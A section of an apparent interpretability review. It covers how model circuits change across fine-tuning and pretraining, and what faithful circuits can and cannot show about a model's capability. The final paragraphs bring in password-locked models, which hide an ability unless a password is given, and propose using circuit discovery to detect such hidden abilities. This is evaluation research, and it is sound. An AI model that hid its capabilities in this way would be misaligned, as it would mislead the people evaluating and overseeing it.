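### Circuits before and after training

Comparing a model's circuits before and after training might show whether the training revealed an ability or created it. Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that the effects of fine-tuning are superficial and easy to undo with further training. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied circuits in 7-billion-parameter models and found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same for the Mary-and-John task. Fine-tuning made the existing heads more effective and led other heads to perform the same functions. One of these, a head in layer 10, began to act as a Name Mover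 Head after three passes through the training data.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, point out that such studies used tasks the models could already do well. They instead fine-tuned models, mainly Pythia-1.4B, on five kinds of maths problem that the models did badly at first, including sums and least common multiples. At ten points during training, they used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of connections as the circuit. The circuit's components mostly stayed the same, but its connections changed two to three times as fast as the components did, especially in the middle layers. They describe the result as a new circuit.

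It is hard to say how much of that change is real. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched one unaltered model repeatedly and found circuits with an average Jaccard index of only 0.39. Their task and search method were different, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but one would need a similar baseline for maths problems before attributing every altered connection to training.

The most important result for measuring capability is that the circuits were about as faithful before training as after it. Faithfulness was above 80% on every task but one, where it started at 77.5%, even though the models got most answers wrong before training. Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that their circuits are valid regardless of how well the model performs. For an evaluator, the result confirms that a faithful circuit may only reproduce a model's mistakes, so finding a faithful circuit for addition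 is no evidence that the model can add.

Pretraining offers a cleaner comparison because the model starts with random weights and no abilities. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of text, searching for circuits at 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Name Mover Heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, as the models became able to do the Mary-and-John task or just before. Later, particular heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, while the overall procedure stayed the same. An inspector who had recorded which heads do the work at one checkpoint could therefore find them inactive at another and wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability. *Crosscoding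 Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) matches features instead of heads between checkpoints, and likewise finds that some appear, some persist and some disappear.

The timing of the Name Mover Heads is encouraging, because it suggests that the parts of a mechanism appear no later than the performance they support. But Tigges and colleagues identified those heads from earlier studies of models that could already do the task. They also say that circuits from early checkpoints, when a model performs badly, are generally not meaningful.

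Li and Subramani had the same difficulty when they tracked OLMo-2-1B over about 4 trillion tokens of training. Its accuracy on addition and two other tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so removing a circuit could not reduce performance much, and their necessity score was hard to interpret. The score would be just as hard to interpret for a password-locked model tested without its password.

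Locked models would allow a direct test of circuit discovery, but none of these studies ran it. Researchers could find the circuit for a task with the password in the prompt, then search again without the password to see whether they find the same mechanism. They would also need a control model trained only on the weak answers, in which the search should find nothing.
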